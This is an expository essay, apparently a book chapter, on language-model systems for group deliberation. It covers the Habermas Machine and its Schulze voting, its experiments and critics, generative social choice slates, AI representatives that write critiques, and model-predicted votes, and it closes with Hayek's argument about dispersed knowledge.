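The machine uses the Schulze method to combine rankings. Several hundred organisations use this voting rule, mostly for internal elections. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018), written by the method's inventor, lists the Debian software project among the early adopters.

The rule is designed for cases in which majorities run in a circle. Suppose nine people rank three statements:

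| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

Statement A beats statement B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so whichever statement wins, a majority would have preferred another one.

The Schulze method also counts indirect victories. If A beats B and B beats C, there is a path from A to C. A path's strength is that of its weakest link, so this one has a strength of 6, the smaller of 6 and 7. For each pair of statements, the method compares the strongest path in one direction with the strongest path in the other.

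| Pair | Strongest path from the first | Strongest path from the second | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A to B: 6 | B to C to A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A to B to C: 6 | C to A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B to C: 7 | C to A to B: 5 | B |

The method ranks A ahead of both other statements, so A wins. Five of the nine people preferred C to A, but the method overrides that majority because it was the narrowest of the three.

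Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because it keeps near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. This matters when one model writes all 16 drafts from the same opinions, since many of the drafts will be alike. Suppose three of five people prefer a compromise and two prefer a different draft. If the compromise comes in three versions and each of its supporters likes a different one best, the other draft would win a count of first choices with two votes. The Schulze method compares drafts in pairs, so every version of the compromise beats the other draft by 3 to 2, and one of those versions wins.

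Small groups can still produce ties. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) restates Schulze's result that the method always produces a single winner if no two links are equally strong. Sixteen drafts form 120 pairs, but when five people rank every draft, a majority can only be 3 to 2, 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. Many links will therefore be equally strong, and if two drafts tie for first place, something other than the predicted rankings has to break the tie.

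### A simulated vote followed by a real one

The predicted rankings are simulated answers that no participant has actually given. The reward model estimates how a person would rank the statements, much as a model in silicon sampling estimates how a simulated respondent would answer a survey. The participant's opinion serves as the backstory, and it should be a better one than a list of demographic facts because the person has just written it about the question under discussion.

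The real votes provide a check that silicon sampling lacks, and the table shows where people's input enters.

| Stage | What participants supply | What the models supply |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Opinions | The wording, and sometimes new proposals |
| Simulated election | Nothing beyond their opinions | A ranking of 16 drafts for each person |
| First vote | Rankings of four statements | Nothing |
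| Revision | Critiques | New drafts and new predicted rankings |
| Second vote and final choice | Rankings and a preference | Nothing |

But people can only vote on statements that won a simulated election. If the reward model's predictions for a participant are wrong in the same way each time, the drafts that person would have liked best may never reach the ballot. Even if the vote shows that the group dislikes all four statements, it can't show whether one of the 60 discarded drafts was better.

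*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that a reward model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. The model would then fill in their ballots wrongly more often, and giving every ballot the same weight would not correct this.

Participants may also vote for an idea that none of them had suggested. In a session on compulsory voting described in *Habermas Machine*, the winning statement proposed that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion. The model introduced this proposal but didn't impose it, since the participants endorsed it in a real vote.

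### What a participant can and cannot correct

The Habermas Machine has to leave out much of what group members write. Five opinions of average length total about 325 words, while the machine's statements averaged 126 words in one of the experiments. In a discussion of maternity care, for example, the statement might omit one member's point that the bus reaches the new clinic too late for morning appointments.

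If the winning statement omits the bus, she can say so in her critique, and the revised drafts may include it. She can also object that the statement misrepresents her. But she can't edit the text or put her own wording to the vote. She also can't see the ranking that the reward model predicted for her, so she can't tell whether it was wrong. If none of the machine's statements include the bus, the other four members won't hear about it.

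The experiments used only one round of critiques, although the procedure allows more. If a revised statement introduced a new mistake, participants could rank it lower or go back to the first winner, but they couldn't ask for another correction.

Participants didn't help choose the questions. Tessler and colleagues had Chinchilla generate 10,000 questions from 175 examples and kept about 5,500 after checking them. The machine doesn't check facts, so if several people believe something false, their mistake may end up in the statement. In an ordinary assembly, another member or an expert might challenge the claim. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation, but participants using the Habermas Machine never speak to each other.

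In the final choice, participants must pick one of two statements and cannot reject both. Someone who disagrees with both can record this only in the ratings. The statement may still begin "We believe", and Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present such a text as unanimous when it is not.

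## What happened when people used machine-written consensus statements

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine in seven experiments in 2023. Of the 5,734 participants in the whole project, about 2,950 took part in these experiments, and most of the others supplied training data. The team recruited nearly everyone through a crowdsourcing website, paid them more than the living wage, and registered its sample sizes and main analyses in advance. The system used Chinchilla, a model from 2022, so a version built on a leading model of 2026 might perform quite differently.

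### Competing with human mediators

One experiment compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus for each statement their group preferred, which could raise their pay by about half. On each question, the other members read one statement by the mediator and one by the machine. Nobody wrote critiques, so the experiment compared only first attempts.

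Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The estimate was 57.5% (95% interval 53.5% to 61.4%) in a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers from the same people and groups. Participants also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly and rated them higher for quality. The machine's statements had 1.36 times the odds of being rated above any given point on the endorsement scale, and 1.54 times the odds on the quality scale.

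The machine's advantage over the human writers is real but modest, and a professional mediator might have done as well. Tessler and colleagues consider speed and scale more important. The machine wrote in seconds what took people several minutes, and an organisation with hundreds of groups would struggle to find a trained mediator for each.

The machine's statements were also longer, at 126 words on average compared with 105, and length affected participants' ratings. They still received higher endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length.

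Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, then judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarising. The paper's opening summary still lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. That claim seems to rest on the machine's better ratings on a separate question about whether a statement expressed its writer's own opinion.

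### What the critiques added

In the three main experiments, 1,692 people in 349 groups held 1,047 discussions using the full procedure, including critiques. They chose the revised statement over the first winning one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

People may prefer a text because it comes later and they have worked on it. The researchers tested this in another experiment with 245 people. After writing their critiques, participants ranked machine-written statements, some generated with the critiques as input and some without. They ranked the statements generated with the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for length. Participants saw both kinds of statement after the same amount of effort, so this is good evidence that the critiques themselves improved the text.

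### Agreement before and after

Participants also rated their own position on each question before and after the whole session. The researchers measured a group's agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points (80% minus 20%), and one that splits three to two scores 20.

As a control, 372 people in 75 groups read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator and no group statement. The intervals below are approximate and calculated from the published standard errors.

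| Experiment | Change in agreement, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment 1 | +8.6 | 4.9 to 12.3 |
| Main experiment 2 | +9.3 | 6.4 to 12.2 |
| Main experiment 3 | +5.9 | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| Reading each other's opinions | −0.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 |

When one person in a group of five switches from the smaller side to the larger, that adds 40 points, so an average gain of 8 points equals one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first experiment still rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

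The surveys after each discussion had similar results. In 60% of cases participants reported that their view had not changed, and in 30% that it had moved towards the group's. Yet in two-thirds of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view. Some may have found that the statement expressed their existing view better than they had.

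In the control, reading other people's opinions was not enough to bring groups together. This doesn't show which part of the mediation was responsible, because the control groups also wrote no critiques and read unpolished text by other participants. In Tessler and colleagues' experiment with human mediators, which had no critiques either, views converged about as much in the rounds where the human's statement won. This suggests that a shared statement can bring views closer together whoever writes it. But the analysis was exploratory, and the human mediators may have won mostly on questions where agreement was easier.

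### How much weight minorities received

A group can also become more united because the minority gives in. Members disagreed at the start of 803 of the 1,047 discussions. Depending on the experiment, opinion moved towards the majority in 29% to 32% of discussions and towards the minority in 20% to 26%.

To find out whether the statements themselves favoured the majority, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question they embedded a plain "no" answer, $a$, and a plain "yes" answer, $b$. The position of any other text $t$ on the line between them can be written as

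$$p(t)=\frac{(t-a)\cdot(b-a)}{\lVert b-a\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for the "no" text and 1 for the "yes" text. They then treated the position of each group statement as a weighted average of the positions of the members' opinions, and added up the weights on the minority's opinions.

Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements gave the minority's opinions an average weight of about 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of members (29%). The statements revised after the critiques gave them somewhat more weight, about 0.36 on average (standard error 0.03). For example, if the minority's opinions sit at 0.2 and the majority's at 0.8, a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at about 0.63, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at about 0.58.

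This is reassuring about the general direction of the statements, but the method only measures how far a text leans towards yes or no. Even that measure is rough, since the positions of the written opinions explained 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings. A statement on maternity care could fall exactly where it should between supporters and opponents of a closure and still leave out the problem of the bus that arrives too late. The outside judges, who read the statements themselves, did not find the machine better than human mediators at including the minority's view.

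### The virtual citizens' assembly

For the last experiment, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits citizens' assemblies, found 200 people who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online in groups for an hour a week for three weeks in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. The assembly had no experts and no fact-finding stage.

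Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as the crowdsourced groups had, and agreement within groups rose again. All the groups discussed the same questions, so Tessler and colleagues could also check whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
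| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two and marginal for the other three. With nine questions tested, a marginal result or two could easily be due to chance. Views on Brexit did not change at all. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

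If the model favoured one side, its statements might have pushed every group the same way. The researchers checked whether groups that received more statements on the "agree" side moved further in that direction. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model did not explain the shifts. That conclusion seems too strong, because the estimate was positive, at 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is compatible with no effect and with a moderate one. The test would also miss a slant that affected every group equally, and the assembly had no comparison group without the machine that could reveal one.

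### Deliberation without conversation

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, argues in Communications of the ACM that the procedure should not count as deliberation because participants never speak to each other. He compares it to shutting people in separate pods. He thinks arguments and emotional reactions help people understand what others value, so a process without them loses much of the benefit. He adds that many theorists of deliberative democracy now emphasize pluralism and conflict more than rational consensus.

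The machine's name is also open to dispute. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Alessandro Volpe that Habermas sees consensus as something people presuppose when they argue in earnest, not as a goal that deliberation should be organised to achieve. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces.

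In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that the procedure leaves people with two tasks, writing opinions and judging statements, and that they do both in private. A language model also proposed the questions, so he argues that the system set the political agenda too. This objection to agenda-setting applies more to the experiments than to the technique, since a council could use the machine on a question its residents had chosen.

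Tessler and colleagues, who designed the system, partly concede the main objection by acknowledging that participants lose non-verbal cues and the chance to build relationships. In return, nobody can dominate the conversation, and people may write more frankly when the others won't know who holds which view. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, a later paper by members of the team, leaves open whether trust and empathy are necessary for a good proposal, or for people to accept it afterward. It also reports that, in the surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome, often said they had learned about other views, and almost never felt unwanted pressure.

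Those answers describe how participants felt about the process. The experiments did not measure what participants thought of each other, so we don't know whether supporters of a lower voting age gained respect for its opponents. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Five colleagues who need an agreed paragraph can manage without gaining respect for each other's views. But members of a citizens' assembly may have to defend a recommendation to people who dislike it, and they are less prepared to do so if they have never heard the other side speak.

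### Whether agreement on a text commits anyone

People can endorse a statement because it is too vague to object to. Two members of a group might both accept that the minimum wage should rise "at a pace businesses can afford" but disagree about every specific proposal.

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean shared conviction. People may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, or because the statement accurately describes where they disagree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* describes the statements as proposals for further discussion, not as binding policy. This defence is sensible, but it limits what an official can do with the results, because a high endorsement score can't show that the group would support any particular bill.

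Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, examined whether vagueness actually wins support. They measure ambiguity by applying a text to concrete cases. For the minimum wage, a case might be a 10% rise that exempts small shops. Raters say whether the text permits the case and whether it prohibits it, and each rater's two answers combine into a verdict between 0 (prohibited) and 1 (permitted). If the average verdict on case $j$ is $\bar x_j$, the ambiguity score over $m$ cases is

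$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}4\,\bar x_j(1-\bar x_j).$$

A case scores 1 if the raters split evenly, 0.36 if 27 out of 30 say "permitted", and 0 if they all agree. A rater who can't tell whether the text covers the case counts as half.

Dong and colleagues applied the measure of ambiguity to about 70 machine-written statements on each of eight topics. Each statement came from a group with at least one supporter and one opponent. As ambiguity increased, fewer participants strongly agreed with the statement, and more agreed slightly or stayed neutral. The share who disagreed hardly changed, so vaguer statements did not win over opponents. In four public discussions on Pol.is, a website where people vote on each other's short statements, they also found no consistent sign that ambiguous statements attracted more support from both camps.

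This is only moderate evidence against the suspicion that the machine succeeds by being vague. The scores are relative, so they can show that one machine-written statement is vaguer than another but not whether the machine's statements are vague in general. The raters were also simulated. In a test on 20 American campus speech policies, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with real people's scores, and nobody has checked them on the British statements. The analysis did not adjust for statement length. Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's two lead designers, is also an author of the new study, so it is not an independent check.

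### Mistakes in the opinions

The machine doesn't check facts, so it can repeat a group's mistakes. Tessler and colleagues point out that other democratic processes share this weakness, and they recommend using the machine within a larger process that could include expert testimony.

That would deal with much of the problem, but the experiments did not test it. Even the citizens' assembly had no experts, so when support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose by 12 points, the participants had seen no new evidence except what the model passed on from each other's writing. They may have considered the question more carefully than before, but the experiment gives no reason to think they were better informed.

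*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* suggests adding an AI assistant that answers factual questions, either from balanced material that the organisers have checked or by searching the web. Participants could also challenge each other's claims in a side discussion. The essay acknowledges that such an assistant could favour one conclusion through its choice of facts. Adding it would also bring much more of the model's own knowledge into a procedure that otherwise relies mainly on what participants write.

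### Persuasion by good writing

People may also have moved towards the group statement because it was well written and seemed impartial. Sætra worries that participants who regard an AI system as neutral will examine its statements less critically than a person's.

Some results suggest that more than this was happening. Participants preferred statements based on their critiques to equally fluent statements that ignored the critiques, so they were paying attention to the content. The amount of majority-leaning text that people read did not predict how far they moved towards the majority. Views also sometimes converged when an amateur had written the winning statement.

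None of this properly separates the two explanations. The groups in the control read each other's rough paragraphs, while the other groups read polished statements that combined everyone's views. A better control would have the same model rewrite each opinion in equally polished prose without combining them. If those groups converged as well, the polished writing would explain much of the convergence. Researchers could also give some groups a fluent but deliberately slanted statement and see how many people followed it. Participants' reports that they felt no pressure are little help, because people persuaded by good prose don't usually feel pressured.

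This question would matter more with a stronger model. Such a model might represent a group's views more accurately than Chinchilla did, but it might also be better at persuading people to accept a statement that misrepresents them.

### From a paid study to politics

Participants earned the same basic pay whatever their group decided, and no law changed as a result. In a real dispute, a trade union or a developer could ask its supporters to submit extreme opinions to try to shift the compromise. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* acknowledges that the system assumes sincere answers and that repeat users might learn to manipulate it. It also leaves open whether participants would act in good faith when the stakes are real, how to keep their opinions private, and who should train and run the system.

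*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants did not see any statements, so they might have changed their minds after trying the process. But if sceptics don't take part, even a system that treats every participant equally will produce statements that leave out their views.

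Even a group that reaches a sincere and well-informed agreement may have no influence. *Public opinion alone won’t save democracy* (2024), by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik, appeared in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine paper. Nyhan and Titiunik argue that research on individual behaviour is not enough, and that preventing democratic erosion requires "an equal focus on political institutions, electoral rules ..." (quoted by the science writer Philip Ball).

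Their argument doesn't undermine the experimental results, but it makes them less relevant to the "increasingly divided world" that Tessler and colleagues hope to help. Politicians who gain votes from a conflict have little reason to adopt a compromise that five strangers found acceptable. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, similarly object that attention to the technology distracts from the weaknesses of citizens' panels. Palomo Hernández also suspects that such research serves as marketing for Google, because a visible public benefit makes people less inclined to demand regulation. This suspicion is a reason to want tests by outside researchers, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

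### Later systems and a council trial

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments. The citizens' assembly repeated part of them with a new sample, but the same researchers ran it. They have published their data, so others can at least check the analyses. All the results come from groups of at most five people in the United Kingdom.

The designers hope to reach far larger groups. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* imagines 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements from each cluster of ten tables, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at each stage. The essay warns that a system trained to maximise endorsement might produce short, bland statements for large groups, and that nobody could easily tell whether a summary of 1,000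 opinions included opinions that no one had expressed. A point raised by only one resident could also be lost in any of the three rounds of summarising.

Other systems keep the conversation between people. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three allocated money to charities, and in some groups a language model joined the chat as facilitator. People rated how far they felt heard at 4.5 on average without the facilitator and 4.4 with either of two versions of it. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in every case. The facilitator did no harm on these measures but had no visible benefit. The study tested help with a live discussion, so it neither supports nor undermines the Habermas Machine's results.

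*Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the main limit on systems like the Habermas Machine, because people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This would save participants time, but those same steps are how people correct the Habermas Machine, and a representative's criticism of a statement is another prediction about the person it represents.

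Public bodies have begun to try related methods. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a trial in the London borough of Camden, part of a €1 million project that the think tank runs with two councils and other partners. More than 1,200 residents first answered a question about what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. From these residents, the organisers randomly selected a group of 41 that reflected the borough's population to attend three online sessions on adult social care. They then asked residents across the borough to comment on the resulting ideas, and the group met again to reach its conclusions.

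The 41 residents in the trial talked to each other directly, so it did not test the Habermas Machine's method. Demos reports that they bonded and gave very positive feedback. Part of the discussion was audio-only, which the organisers thought might make it easier to speak up. It did not seem to make much difference, and several participants said they would rather have seen each other.

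## Choosing several statements for a divided public

The Habermas Machine searches for one statement that a whole group can endorse, but on some questions any such statement would have almost no content. Suppose 50 of 100 people want abortion to be legal in all cases and 50 want it banned. They rate statements from 0 ("captures my view very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). A statement supporting either side would get a 6 from half of them and a 0 from the rest. A statement that abortion is a difficult subject might get a 2 from everyone, but an official would learn nothing from it about what people want. With two statements, one for each side, all 100 people would have a statement they rate 6.

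*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed using a language model to write a slate, a short list of statements that represents the public proportionally. The name comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. An ordinary vote needs a fixed set of options. The Brexit referendum, one of the paper's examples, offered only two, so nobody could vote for a compromise even if one would have had more support. With a language model, any statement someone could write can be a candidate.

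A slate of statements describes public opinion but does not settle disputes, so an official who receives five conflicting statements about abortion still has to decide what the law should be.

### A fair share of the slate

The procedure relies on a model for two tasks. It predicts how highly person $i$ would rate a statement $\alpha$, written $u_i(\alpha)$, and it writes the statement that a given set of people would like best. A statement can please a few people greatly or many people slightly, so Fish and colleagues choose a number $r$ and define the best statement as the one whose $r$-th highest rating is as high as possible. With $r=20$, the model should write a statement that 20 people rate highly, judged by the lowest of those 20 ratings.

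If $n$ people share $k$ statements, every group of $n/k$ people who could agree on a statement deserves one. With 100 people and five statements, that means 20 people. Each person $i$ is matched to one statement on the slate, $\omega(i)$, and each statement represents an equal number of people, give or take one. The slate is fair if there is no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ such that

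$$|S|\ge \frac{n}{k},\qquad u_i(\alpha)\ge\theta\quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta\quad\text{for every } i\in S.$$

For example, 20 people would have a valid complaint if they all gave at least a 5 to some statement that was not chosen, but each rated the statement assigned to them below 5. Fish and colleagues call the absence of such complaints balanced justified representation.

The equal numbers affect how many statements each group gets. Suppose two-thirds of a population hold one view and one-third another, and the slate has three statements. Without the balance requirement, the larger group could get one statement and the smaller group two, because everyone would have a statement they liked. With it, the larger group gets two, even if the two statements say much the same thing.

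The condition protects groups according to their size, regardless of what their members know. If only one person in 100 knows about the late bus to the maternity clinic, a slate of five statements can satisfy the condition without representing her.

### The greedy procedure

The procedure is "greedy" because it picks the best statement available in each round and never goes back. With 100 people and five statements, it works as follows:

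1. The model writes the statement whose 20th-highest rating among all 100 people is as high as possible.
2. The procedure adds it to the slate and matches it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it.
3. It removes those 20 people and repeats the process with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

To see why the result is fair, suppose 20 people would all rate a particular statement at 5 or more. In the first round that removes any of them, all 20 are still available, so the model could have written that statement. The statement it wrote must therefore have a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. Everyone removed in that round, including at least one of the 20, gets a statement they rate at 5 or more.

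This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the group no longer has a complaint once one member is satisfied. The other 19 members may end up with statements they like less.

The proof also assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best possible statement. Finding the best statement becomes harder with more people, because the prompt must describe all of them. Fish and colleagues proved that if opinions could take any form, a procedure whose prompts each covered only an eighth of the population would need exponentially many prompts to guarantee fairness. If opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions, a random sample of people is enough to write each statement. The required sample size doesn't grow with the population, but it grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of statements.

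### The abortion trial

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues tried the procedure on 100 Americans recruited online to match the population by gender and 2020 vote. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes describing their views on abortion, and they rated five example statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted ratings from these descriptions and example ratings.

To test the predictions, the researchers hid one of each person's five ratings and had the model predict it. The average error was 0.93 on the seven-level scale. When two people had rated the same statement differently, the model correctly predicted which of them had rated it higher 83.3% of the time. The procedure relies on this comparison when it chooses which 20 people to match to a statement.

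GPT-4o was less successful at identifying people who could agree with each other. The researchers therefore used a clustering program to find like-minded groups, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and used the predicted ratings to choose among the drafts.

Three of the five final statements supported broadly legal abortion in very similar words. One favored making it illegal in most cases, and one supported allowing it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life. About eight participants had preferred an example statement that allowed abortion only in the first trimester, but they were too few to claim a final statement of their own.

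A new sample of 100 Americans then rated this slate and a second slate of five statements, which GPT-4o had written from a single prompt containing all the original participants' answers. For each slate, the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible.

| Validation sample | Greedy procedure | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
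| People represented "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint (20 needed for a violation) | 5 | 9 |

These ratings come from real people who had not contributed to the slate, so they are good evidence that the statements fit American opinion on abortion. The matching used the same ratings, which makes both slates look somewhat better. The complaints in the last row were limited to statements on the other slate, so the test can't rule out that a fairer statement could have been written.

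The procedure's advantage over a single prompt is small and could well be due to chance in a sample of this size. Abortion is an easy subject for a language model because people have argued about it in public for decades. The original 100 participants never rated the slate, so the trial doesn't show whether the procedure represented each of them correctly.

### When the predictions are wrong

Suppose 20 villagers would all give a 6 to a statement asking for an earlier bus to the clinic, but the model predicts a 3. They would give a 1 to a statement about hospital budgets, but the model predicts a 4. The procedure therefore matches them to the budget statement. All 20 have a complaint, but it doesn't show up in the predicted ratings. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee applies to the preferences the model predicted.

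Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much of the guarantee still holds under such errors, in a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*. They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word budget, so that larger groups get more words. For example, a view held by nine people in ten gets nine-tenths of the words in the slate.

Their guarantee depends on four sizes of error. Every predicted rating is within $\beta$ levels of the truth. When the model writes a statement, it may fall short by $\delta$ levels of approval, reach only a fraction $\gamma$ of the possible supporters, and effectively use only a fraction $\mu$ of the allowed length. A revised version of the greedy procedure then rules out a complaint only if the group is at least

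$$\frac{1}{\gamma\mu}$$

times the normal size and everyone in it falls more than $2\beta+\delta$ levels short of the rating they could all have given the missing statement. For example, if $\gamma=0.8$ and $\mu=1$, a group that would normally need 20 people needs 25.

Prediction error counts twice in the loss of approval because the model can underrate the statement people want and overrate the one they get. If $\beta=1$, the model can predict a rating of 5 both for a statement people would rate at 6 and for one they would rate at 4. Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure using equally inaccurate predictions can guarantee a smaller loss.

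These results depend on the largest prediction error, while the 0.93 in the abortion trial was an average. If some predictions were wrong by three levels, $2\beta$ would be 6, the full width of the scale, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Actual slates may be much better than this worst case, as they were when Boehmer and colleagues simulated random errors, but with errors that large, the evidence for their fairness would have to come from tests.

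Boehmer and colleagues tested their procedure on existing texts, including 80 patients' reviews of an obesity drug and 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They also had GPT-4o write slates from a single prompt, with and without people's texts. They then used a separate GPT-4o prompt to score how well each slate represented each person, from 1 to 6.

| Method | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
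|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| Single prompt with everyone's texts | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| Single prompt with no texts | 3.15 | 2.54 |

The slate that GPT-4o wrote for the drug without seeing any reviews scored almost as well as the full procedure. The equivalent slate for Bowling Green scored a full point lower, possibly because the model's training data contains plenty about the effects of a common drug but little about what one city's residents want.

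The scores are weak evidence, however, because no patient or resident rated anything. The predictions used for scoring also correlated relatively weakly with those used to build the slates. Two accurate predictors of the same preferences should agree, so at least one of them must have been inaccurate, although Boehmer and colleagues present the low correlation as a sign that the evaluation was independent.

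Fish and colleagues suggest a better check, which they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the slate and on statements written by other participants, and the organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed a violation. This would protect the villagers if one of them had written down the request for an earlier bus. But people would have to come back and vote, which removes some of the saving.

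### Letting a model criticise a draft

In generative social choice, people still write their own opinions. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had models write participants' critiques for them in the Habermas Machine's procedure. They trained two sizes of Chinchilla on critiques from 1,332 discussions and tested them on 330 others with different people and questions. Each model received the question, the person's opinion and the draft statement, and sometimes other information about the person.

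In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, reproduced this point. The smaller one, with 1 billion, generated a response that agreed with the draft and praised it for capturing the nuances well. The smaller model would therefore have approved, on the participant's behalf, a text they objected to.

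Jarrett and colleagues argue that a representative should lead to a final statement that participants value as much as the one their own critiques would have produced, even if it doesn't copy their words. When trained models replaced one critique or all of them, predicted approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. Untrained models did clearly worse.

A model that represents a lone dissenter poorly can still meet this standard because, as Jarrett and colleagues observed, the Habermas Machine tends to disregard outlying critiques. This is probably why replacing one person's critique made little difference, even with the worst model, when a second language model compared the final statements. Replacing everyone's critiques made a larger difference, and the larger trained model then did notably better than the others.

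No human judged the results, so the test shows only that one model's critiques led to text that a separate reward model predicted people would like. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge the need for human validation. They intend such representatives for simulations that help design procedures, and don't advocate using them in place of people in real decisions.

### Filling in missing votes

A model could also vote on proposals that a person has not considered. Fifty policy proposals can be paired in 1,225 ways, and few people would compare them all. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used data from volunteers who had chosen between randomly paired proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained six models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on some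 of the choices and tested them on others.

The baseline was a "bundle rule", which assumes that people always choose the proposals of the candidate closest to their stated political orientation. The models predicted individual choices more accurately, so they had learned something about where people disagree with their own side. The bundle rule is fairly easy to beat, though, since many people like some of the other side's policies.

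The 2026 version of the study also reports that the collective result from a random sample of participants was closer to the preferences of all participants when predictions were added to the sample. This differs from adding invented respondents to a poll, because the models had learned from participants' choices. But the result was compared with the preferences of volunteers, who may not resemble Brazilians in general.

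An organiser can't tell from a model's accuracy whether its predictions will change which option wins. Suppose 1,000 residents must choose between evening buses and a car park, and 55% prefer the buses. A random sample of 400 residents votes, with 220 for the buses, and a model predicts the votes of the other 600.

| | Model errs equally on both sides | Model errs more on bus supporters |
|---|---|---|
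| Correct for bus supporters | 80% | 70% |
| Correct for car park supporters | 80% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 79% |
| Total votes for the buses | 538 | 478 |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but the car park wins with the second one. The 400 real votes alone would have given the right answer. If the model had not been trained on those votes, the organiser could also use them to correct the model's error through prediction-powered inference.

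## What a model cannot know until people are asked

Models that fill in people's missing votes or answer as simulated respondents work from what people have already said. Sometimes the answer an official needs doesn't follow from any of it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) explained why a central authority may lack knowledge that its citizens have. He was writing about planned economies, but much of his argument also applies to simulated publics.

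### Hayek's argument

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could ever have that information, because it exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" in the minds of separate individuals.

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, by which he meant knowledge of general rules. But almost everyone also knows something about "the particular circumstances of time and place" that other people don't. One person knows which cargo ships will sail half empty, and another knows of an idle machine. Such facts are valuable, though often only for a short time.

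A planning board can't collect this knowledge as statistics, because statisticians have to group things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The knowledge also keeps changing. Hayek thought economists underestimated the small daily changes in an economy because they looked at totals, which are much steadier than the details.

Prices solve part of the problem. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. The few people who know about it buy or sell differently, the price rises, and users everywhere economise on tin without knowing why. Hayek compared the price system to a telecommunications network. The system works because people act on what they know, so nobody has to write it down or report it.

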